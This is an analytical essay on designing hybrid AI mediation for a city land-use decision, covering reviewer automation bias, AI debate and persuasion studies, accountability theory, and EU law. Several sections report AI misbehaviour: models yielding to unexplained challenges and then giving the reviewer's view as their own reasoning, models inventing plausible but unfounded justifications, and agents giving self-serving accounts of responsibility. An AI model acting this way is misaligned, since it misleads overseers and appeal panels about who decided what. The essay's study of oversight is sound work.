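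The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. A city that lets its head of planning approve with one click but demands a written justification for a rejection would therefore encourage approval. Making corrections easy doesn't guarantee that people will make them, though, since only 8 of 91 HABERMOLT users had ever revised an opinion.

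### Showing the reviewer only the draft

A reviewer who sees only the mediating model's draft gets a single account of the case. The closest experimental setup is "consultancy" in debate research, where one AI adviser argues for an answer and a person decides whether to believe it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how an AI adviser affects people's judgments of factual claims about COVID-19. When the adviser argued against what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. It fell further, from 65.5% to 52.6%, among people who started with mainstream scientific views. The adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

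These advisers were instructed to defend one side, even when it was wrong. A mediating model has neutral instructions and should be right more often, so the experiment probably overstates the danger of showing reviewers only the draft. It does show that reviewers who see only one account have little protection when that account is wrong.

Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A sentence saying that the families accept a clubroom is easy to check if it links to the relevant line of their brief. A paragraph explaining why the market best balances everyone's interests gives the head of planning more to read but little to verify.

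### Adding the advocates' objections

If each advocate can attach an objection to the draft, the reviewer can compare the draft with those objections. Experiments in which people judge a debate between two AI models come closest to this arrangement.

In earlier experiments, including those of Khan and colleagues in 2024, the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. In this setup, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. Later work found no consistent benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The city's situation is between these two, because the head of planning can open every brief and interview but won't have time to read them all.

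In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without giving the debaters a hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the adviser. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

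Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate group had more room to improve because it started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and it ended only modestly above that level. Opposed arguments helped, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, so they are a weak safeguard.

When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers by vote, giving more confident judges more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. For a panel that hears appeals against the city's decision, this suggests having members record their own conclusions before they talk.

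The judges' confidence was also informative about their accuracy. Across the debate and group experiments, judgments made with at least 85% confidence after reading were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of all judgments. A head of planning could use her own doubt to decide which cases to send to a colleague.

These questions had correct answers. The same kind of debate could help the reviewer decide whether the traders' forecast is sound, but it can't show that she has given the residents' sleep the right weight against the families' childcare, because there is no answer key for that.

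### AI devil's advocates in groups

Researchers have also put an AI objector into group discussions. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this with groups that make decisions with AI assistance, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on people who disagree with more powerful colleagues, in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They assigned 96 people to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" in the majority and one dissenting "junior". The groups discussed problems such as which candidate to promote.

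In one version, an AI agent regularly questioned the majority's view, which improved the atmosphere and raised satisfaction. In a second version, the junior could also send the agent a private objection, which the agent rephrased and posted as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less satisfied and less safe speaking up.

A mediating model that rewrites the families' objection as part of its own prose resembles the second version. It may be better for the head of planning to read the objection under the families' name and in words they have approved. The comparison is imperfect because the juniors were individuals in a hierarchy, and their authorship was hidden to protect them from retaliation.

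Lee and colleagues set out to measure safety, participation, satisfaction and workload, so their experiment doesn't show whether an objector leads to better decisions. After a similar study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposed a model in which moderate challenge improves decisions but too much overloads the group. The model is hypothetical, but a city with twenty advocates would have reason to test it.

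### Making the reviewer argue with the AI

A reviewer with access to the full exchange could follow how each argument fared and question the model about it. No experiment here compares this format with the two shorter ones. The closest evidence comes from a system that makes people discuss their disagreements with an AI model before deciding.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, asked 153 people with experience of graduate admissions to predict whether applicants would get an offer. One group worked alone. A second made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and could change their answer. A third also predicted first, but had to state how much weight they gave each part of the application, such as grades. The AI showed its own weights, the participant and the AI discussed where they differed, and either could change its assessment.

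| Measure | Explained recommendation | Discussion with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 29% | 32% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 5.52 | 4.47 |

Discussion reduced blind acceptance without significantly increasing how often people rejected good advice (third row). Many participants said that arguing with the AI had exposed its flaws, such as a tendency to mark down applicants from Asia.

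Ma and colleagues chose borderline applicants on whom people and the AI disagreed, and each participant judged only four. That explains why the 65% figure is so much higher than the 7% from pathology, which covered every assessment. The study also suggests that a common remedy, having people decide before they see the AI's advice, may not be enough. Earlier research found that this reduces reliance on AI, but here both groups decided first, and people who saw an explained recommendation still adopted most of the AI's wrong answers.

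People given the explained recommendation were also more confident than those who worked alone, but no more accurate. Those who had to discuss were less satisfied than people working alone, and one was annoyed at having to look for evidence. A city that chooses its review screen by asking officials which they like may therefore end up with the one that leads to less checking.

### Persuasion of the reviewer

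Giving the reviewer more of the advocates' arguments also gives the advocates more chances to persuade her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

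The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. After further coaching, in which the debaters practised against the AI, it still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real-money donations.

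Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Longer messages also gave advocates more influence in the budget simulations by Anthis and colleagues, so a city has two reasons to limit message length. An AI advocate would still pose a risk under such a limit, because a system that ties with coached champions is very persuasive.

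In these conversations, nobody argued the other side, but the head of planning would hear from three advocates, whose arguments might partly cancel out. She also knows more about planning than most people, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). The problem is more serious if all three advocates and the mediating model share the same mistake, because then every persuasive text she reads supports it.

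Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in attitude rather than accuracy, and a person who changes their mind after hearing good evidence hasn't been misled. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that persuasive models can improve judgment when they oppose each other under strict length limits. A city could reproduce both conditions by requiring at least one objection to every draft and giving the objection as much space as the main argument.

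### When the reviewer changes the model's mind

The reviewer also influences the model. Suppose the head of planning tells the mediating model, without saying why, that its draft undervalues the park. If the model has good grounds for its recommendation, it should ask for her reasons, but it may instead produce a new draft that favours the park.

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, studied this in auditing, where accountants check a company's figures. A model played a senior associate on an audit team, whose work a partner reviews. It estimated how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for a cost such as unpaid bills. In one case, the company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. The model then received a message saying that someone thought its estimate was too high or too low, and that there was no new information.

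The experiment covered 12 model settings and 9,050 such follow-up messages, including neutral ones. A challenge from the partner in charge of the audit shifted the average estimate significantly in nine settings. Asking a model to confirm its answer made little difference in most settings. Some models changed their estimates in both directions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its estimate in 75% of trials when the partner called it too high, and raised it in every trial when the partner called it too low. Others moved mainly toward the higher, more cautious figure. GPT-6 Astra never lowered its estimate and raised it in 8% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 lowered it in 11% and raised it in 44%.

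The models were much firmer with the company's own finance chief, who had an interest in the answer. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never moved toward the company's figure when he asked them to. They often gave way to a reviewer from another firm, so the deciding factor seems to be whether the challenger had a stake in the answer. A mediating model that behaved the same way might resist the traders' advocate but yield to the head of planning, whose preferences would look disinterested.

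When the models changed their estimates, they usually justified the new figure from the case materials and mentioned the challenger less than half the time. The final rationale would then present the reviewer's opinion as the model's own reasoning.

In the city's case, the second draft might say that the park is the best use because residents need quiet. The head of planning then approves it. A trader appeals, and the panel sees that a neutral model and an experienced official both chose the park. The second draft came from her remark, so the two judgments aren't independent, though they look that way to the panel. She could even truthfully tell the panel that she had followed the model's recommendation. Whatever the law counts as meaningful review, the panel can't hold her to account for a choice recorded as the model's.

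Wang didn't define a correct estimate, so some of the revisions may have been improvements. A comment from a senior colleague is also a legitimate reason to check one's work. The experiment used one fictional company and one challenge at a time, with no human auditors for comparison. The record still misleads its readers, whether the new figure is better or worse.

Wang recommends keeping the whole exchange, including every challenge and override, instead of only the final rationale. The city could also save the model's first draft before the head of planning sees it, and have her record any changes to it under her own name. Another proposal, which Wang hasn't tested, is to instruct the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence.

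In a related test, *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compared AI reviewers that could freely override another agent with ones whose overrides had to pass an evidence check. Over 96 planning tasks per model, the check raised the share of optimal answers by 6.3 percentage points for one small model and lowered it by 2.1 for another. Requiring reviewers to copy out a key figure also helped one model and hurt the other. A fuller record lets an appeal panel find out what happened, but it doesn't necessarily improve the original decision.

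### What the reviewer has time to read

The three formats differ most in how much reading they require. In this illustrative example, suppose the head of planning has six hours for 12 decisions a day, or 30 minutes each, and reads a 500-word page in two minutes. The mediating model's draft is two pages long, and each of the three advocates may add a one-page objection. The supporting material consists of three five-page briefs and about nine pages of messages. The message total assumes that each advocate sends five messages of 294 words, the average length of an AI reply in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, which comes to 4,410 words.

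| What she reads | Pages per case | Minutes per case | Hours for 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Draft and three objections | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Draft, objections, briefs and messages | 29 | 58 | 11.6 |

Reading the full record would take the reviewer almost twice her working time, not counting time to think about it. Shortening the messages to 54 words each would reduce them to less than two pages, but the full record would still take about 43 minutes to read because of the briefs.

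If the reviewer reads only the draft and objections, she has 20 minutes left per case. She could also read the remaining 24 pages in each of three of the 12 cases, which would take 144 minutes and leave her eight minutes a case to check sources and decide. The city can still store the full record of all 12 cases for a later appeal.

This plan depends on choosing the right three cases. If the reviewer always picks those with the strongest objections, advocates have a reason to object strongly to everything. Picking some at random would prevent that and would also let the city estimate how many errors she misses in the cases she doesn't review.

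The mediating model's uncertainty could guide the rest of the selection, but models of similar accuracy may differ in how well they identify their doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For the 240 decisions in the illustrative month, those rates would mean 94 and 71 reviews. A city that compares mediating models on accuracy alone could miss that one would give the same official 23 more cases to review each month.

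## Legal and institutional analysis of who answers for the decision

A reviewer who misses many errors might still be worth having if she answers for them. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents for legal work, describes making a person the final arbiter as a way to ensure "ultimate legal accountability". Supporters of hybrid designs likewise expect the head of planning's approval to keep one identifiable party accountable. But a signature makes someone accountable only if others can question her about the decision, and if she was able to know and do enough beforehand for the questions to be fair.

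### An actor and a forum

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the city's case, the head of planning is the actor and the appeal panel is one forum. She could face informal consequences, such as publicity that damages her career, or the forum could block or amend her decision. Some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise she is only supplying information.

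This definition excludes transparency and consultation, both of which hybrid designs are good at producing. Publishing every brief and message makes the process transparent, but Bovens doesn't count transparency as accountability because it doesn't ensure that any particular forum will examine the record. He doesn't count consultation either, because it gathers views before a decision, while accountability mainly means explaining the decision afterwards. The school families' right to correct the draft may lead to a better decision, but it gives nobody the power to call the head of planning to account, so the city still needs the appeal panel.

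She will also face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Councillors may ask whether the market is popular, a court whether the decision was lawful, auditors whether it was worth the money, and a professional body whether she met its standards. Because these forums apply different criteria, they may judge her differently even if she is the only accountable party.

Whoever is accountable for a decision in a hybrid design must also be able to change it. Bovens's definition of accountability does not require this, and in practice a forum can demand explanations from someone who had very little control.

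### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible. Bovens lists four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the whole organisation to account instead of looking for responsible individuals. It can make the most senior official answer for everything, as parliaments do with ministers. It can pick any member to answer for the rest, though Bovens thinks this suits only special cases such as small cabinets. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution, which is fairest but requires the most investigation. Hybrid designs usually make the senior official answer for the decision.

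Using computers increases the number of people who contribute to a decision. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) updates four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, identified in 1996. They are the problem of many hands, the habit of treating software faults as inevitable "bugs", the temptation to blame the computer, and companies that own software but disclaim liability for it. Machine learning makes the first barrier worse because developers build on models that other companies have trained. Hundreds of people whom the city will never meet may have worked on a single component.

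When nobody can trace a fault, the person closest to it often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of a human operator who had limited control over the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full, so they shut off pumps that the automatic system had started. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks and the designers had left out the indicator. A head of planning who reads only the mediating model's draft is in a similar position if the draft includes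 the families' acceptance of a clubroom but leaves out their conditions.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A contract that calls the mediating model "decision support" could have the same effect. The model would meet its specification whenever it produced a draft for review, and every error that reached the public would count as the reviewer's.

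Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common moral crumple zones are, and they concern public blame rather than legal liability. A planner also has days to question a draft, while a pilot may have seconds, but the extra time helps only if the city gives her enough of it for each case.

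### The argument for one accountable party

The argument that a hybrid design keeps a single party accountable has four premises: that party signs the decision, has the authority to change it, and has the information to judge it, and the advocates make no binding choices. If all four are true, the head of planning can explain the decision and could have made a different one, so a forum can fairly hold her to account.

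Requiring a signature is easy, but the person who signs may have had little to do with the fault. By the time the head of planning signs, other people have decided which groups get an advocate, what instructions the mediating model receives and which company supplies it. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) warns that blaming individuals for what an organisation did may punish people who couldn't have prevented it, and may also let them "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. Supporters of the hybrid can reply that governments already work this way, since a minister answers to parliament for a whole department and then calls its officials to account. The city can do the same only if its files name the person who made each earlier choice, so that the head of planning can pass the panel's questions on to them.

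Officials may have formal authority to change the result but find it risky to use. If the head of planning approves the market and it fails, she can point to the neutral model that recommended it, but if she overrules the model and the park fails, she takes the blame alone. Officials often protest that they had no choice. Thompson takes this to mean that they didn't choose the range of options, which limits what they answer for but doesn't excuse them. The head of planning still chose to approve the draft when she could have sent it back. A fair panel would ask how hard it was to send back, and the city can make that easier by requiring written reasons for approvals as well as rejections.

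The premise about information is the hardest to satisfy. Reading every file in full would take the head of planning almost twice her working hours, and the files don't contain everything she would need. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, point out that a politician can examine a human adviser's track record and affiliations but can't inspect a model's training data.

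Six models each wrote an official justification for each of 15 Romanian legal changes. The best three came close to the real justifications, averaging over 4.6 out of 5. However, all six invented plausible but unfounded reasons for proposals that arose from particular local politics. The sample is small and other models did the scoring, but a vacant site with its own local history is more like the proposals that arose from local politics than the routine ones that the models handled well.

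Thompson's standard for excusable ignorance partly answers this. An official is responsible for a mistake she didn't specifically foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely and should have taken reasonable precautions. The head of planning therefore doesn't need to read every page, but she needs to know how often the mediating model drops conditions and have a way to catch the omissions. She can't reasonably answer for a flaw in the training data that only the supplier could have found. The premise therefore holds only for errors that a sensible check of the files would reveal.

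Whether advocates make binding choices depends on how their submissions are used. Under a voting rule, an advocate's scores help determine the winner, so one mistaken score can change the outcome from the market to the park. When a model mediates instead, advocates have no vote, but an early concession can still shape every later draft. If the residents' advocate accepts a market that closes at eight, the other advocates have no reason to keep offering a six o'clock closing.

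The city can make every concession provisional until the principal confirms it. Its rules should also state that AI advocates can't commit anyone, because the law often binds people to what a human representative agreed to if the other side reasonably believed the representative had the authority. But the head of planning may never see an option that an advocate abandoned in the first round, so her approval of the final draft doesn't mean she has considered and rejected that option.

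After these replies, the argument supports only the claim that the head of planning can answer for approving the draft and for her checks, while the city as an organisation answers for how it set up the system. This gives the hybrid no advantage over a single-model baseline. The same official could sign that model's draft, which would have fewer people and components behind it. The advocates contribute evidence, because an appeal panel can use each group's written brief to find where a condition disappeared. A single model may leave only the interviews and the result.

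### Three faults at the vacant site

Suppose the market's clubroom opens without paid staff and closes at four instead of six, so it meets neither of the families' conditions. Any of the following faults could have caused this.

| Fault | Who could have known | Who could have acted | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate's brief leaves out the conditions | The families' spokesperson, who read the brief; the advocate's operator, through testing | The spokesperson, by correcting the brief; the operator, by fixing the advocate | The operator for the error; the city for relying on that advocate |
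| The mediating model drops the conditions from its draft | The families, if they saw the draft; the city's technical team, through testing; the head of planning, if she opened the brief | All of them, by sending the draft back or adding a check | The city for using the model without a check; the head of planning for relying on it |
| The head of planning approves without reading | The head of planning; her superior, from her workload | The head of planning, by reading or refusing to sign; her superior, by reducing the workload | The head of planning; her superior, if the workload made reading impossible |

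When the advocate is wrong, the operator could have found the error most easily, by checking the advocate's answers against the families' own. The spokesperson who approved the brief still owes the other families an explanation. Cooper and colleagues note that once the people affected by a system have helped to build it, others can shift the blame onto them when it causes harm. The head of planning could tell the panel that the families had their chance to object. This defence is weak if the omission was hard to notice, and Fell's study of energy agents suggests that people may trust an advocate that doesn't share their views.

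If the brief was right and the mediating model dropped the conditions, nobody at the city wrote the error. The supplier may call it unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this excuse with an imaginary skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate. Its developers can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as one of the 6% they expected. However, a predictable error counts against whoever uses the system without guarding against it. Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) warned that AI summaries might misrepresent people's views or omit points for action, and Xie and colleagues have since measured how often models leave out the limits on a claim. By Thompson's standard, a city that ignored these warnings couldn't use ignorance as an excuse.

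The city can also test whether the omission mattered, which would be nearly impossible with a human committee. Thompson's causal criterion is whether the outcome would have happened without a person's act or omission. To apply it, the city can restore the conditions and run the mediating model again. Suppose the model recommends the unstaffed clubroom in 18 of 20 runs without the conditions, but in only 3 of 20 with them. The omission then probably changed the draft. If the model still recommended the unstaffed clubroom in 17 of 20 runs with the conditions, the city would still have misrepresented the families, but they would find it hard to argue that this was why they did not get the staffed room. The test requires the same version of the model, so the city should have its supplier keep that version available until the appeal period ends.

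The official who signs without reading has the weakest excuse. Thompson rejects the defense that a deputy would have approved the draft anyway, because every deputy could say the same and then nobody would be responsible. The official's superior shares the blame if the workload left no time to read. A moral crumple zone is most likely to form when the official's failure to read coincides with an error by the model, since a headline about an official who didn't read the file is simpler than an account of how the conditions disappeared.

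The city can answer for all three faults, but the head of planning is mainly to blame for only one. If she takes the full penalty every time, the city will have little reason to fix its advocates or its mediating model. Blaming only "the system" is no better. Thompson criticises the official commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to name the individuals at fault, which he thinks made its report less useful to later decision-makers.

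Thompson proposes appointing people to monitor how an organisation works and to make or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if a known defect remains. The city could give this job to someone outside the planning department, with access to the error rates and the power to suspend a model. This involves more people, as Thompson admits, but their responsibilities are clearer.

### Oversight and records under the EU AI Act

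The EU AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the city, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

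These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and access to public benefits, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

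The city's system might never fall under the high-risk rules, because Annex III doesn't list decisions about how to use public land. It does list AI that helps courts to interpret facts and apply the law, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. An EU version of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator would probably count as high-risk. So would a hybrid design that assessed which families were entitled to a public benefit.

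A city that the rules don't cover could adopt them voluntarily, but it would need to add to them. Six months is too short for a building project, because the families may not learn that the clubroom has no staff until the market opens. Article 12 also doesn't specifically mention briefs, objections or earlier drafts, all of which an appeal panel would need.

The Act also divides responsibility between the provider, which makes oversight possible, and the deployer, which has to carry it out. A city that combined several companies' models and put the result into service under its own name could become both provider and deployer. The city would then answer for the system's design and its use, but it would need considerable technical expertise to do both jobs well.

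### When a recommendation already counts as the decision

EU data protection law already applies, and calling an output a recommendation doesn't necessarily avoid it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The German company SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that its scores weren't decisions, because any harm came from the independent decisions of whoever used them.

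The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the bank that refused a loan usually couldn't explain the score and the company that could explain it wouldn't have to.

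Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* highlights the Court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference because the staff nearly always followed the score. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the company that produces the score must therefore comply with Article 22, as well as the lender.

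Under this reasoning, the head of planning's record would matter in a hybrid design. If she approved 239 of 240 drafts unchanged, a court might see little difference between her and the bank. However, the judgment sets no percentage, and good drafts would also produce a high approval rate. The city would have a stronger defence if it could show that she had caught errors it had planted in the drafts.

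The SCHUFA judgment doesn't directly cover the vacant site, because Article 22 protects individuals whose personal data a system processes, and choosing between a park and a market isn't a decision about one person. The judgment would be more relevant if a hybrid design decided which named traders received a stall. The company SCHUFA also calculated scores as part of its own business. The city would usually keep the main legal responsibility if a supplier only ran the mediating model on its instructions. But if the supplier acted independently, the judgment could make both answerable, which weakens the claim that the hybrid has only one accountable party.

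The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a different test, under which a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act relaxed the general restriction on solely automated decisions, but people can still contest a significant one and have a human intervene.

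The British test concerns what the person did, so an official who studied every brief and then approved every draft might satisfy it. That official might still be drawing strongly on the model's output, which is what matters under the SCHUFA judgment. An official who signed without reading would have trouble under both.

### What there is to audit

Advocates give an auditor many more places to look for an error. In a single-model baseline with *n* groups, information passes from *n* interviews into a draft and then to the official, making *n* + 1 handovers. In a hybrid, it passes from each interview to an advocate, from each advocate to the mediating model, from every advocate to every other, and finally to the official. The total is:

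*n* + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1) + 1 = *n*² + *n* + 1

With three groups, that makes 13 handovers instead of 4, and with 20 groups, 421 instead of 21. Not all of them need the same scrutiny, and advocates are easier to follow when they post in one shared thread than when they write to each other privately. But a city with many groups can't expect one person to trace every influence on the draft by hand.

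Storing the messages costs much less than reading them, but people may speak less openly in an interview if their opponents can read it during an appeal. The families might not admit, for instance, that they would settle for a room open until five. The city could publish the briefs and keep the interviews sealed unless the panel needs them to resolve a dispute about what somebody said.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distrust what agents say when asked who was responsible for a result. They paired 800 agents in a game that 764 people had already played. Each partner chose a location on a scale from safe with small rewards to dangerous with large rewards, and the pair went to the midpoint between their choices. After every round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

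Both people and agents moved toward their partners' choices, and both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. Among people, the two tendencies were related. Those whose choices gave more weight to their partner's outcome were less self-serving when they assigned credit and blame (correlation −0.25). Among agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to a statistically insignificant −0.04 when Okada and colleagues controlled for the distance between the partners.

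The agents claimed more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. But their answers revealed little about how far an agent would compromise, and Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight. All the agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the game had no advocates or mediating model, so the result may not hold for newer systems. Either way, the city can learn more by comparing an advocate's messages with its brief to see directly what the advocate conceded.

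### Who appoints and supplies the advocates

Thompson argues that people who oversee an organisation must be independent of it and knowledgeable about it. He considers financial dependence the most obvious threat to independence. Advocates have a similar problem, although they don't oversee the city. If the planning department chooses and pays for them, the residents' advocate depends on the department whose recommendation it may need to argue against. If the groups pay, the traders may be able to afford a more influential model than the families. The council could instead give every group the same allowance through an office outside the planning department. Each group would choose from a list of approved advocates, and the office would have to answer for that list.

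Buying every model from one company gives the city a single firm to contact when something goes wrong. But the advocates, the mediating model and any model that audits them may then miss the same problems. Using several companies may not remove this risk. Lucau and Voicu warn that if commercial models learn from similar data, one that monitors another may miss the most widespread failures. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for each to blame another. When the families' conditions are left out, the advocate's supplier can insist that the brief was clear, and the mediating model's supplier can deny it. Both suppliers' contracts may also disclaim liability.

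The city could hire one firm to answer for the whole chain, as a main contractor answers for its subcontractors. The contract would need to give the city access to every supplier's logs, and the firm would probably charge more for accepting the risk.
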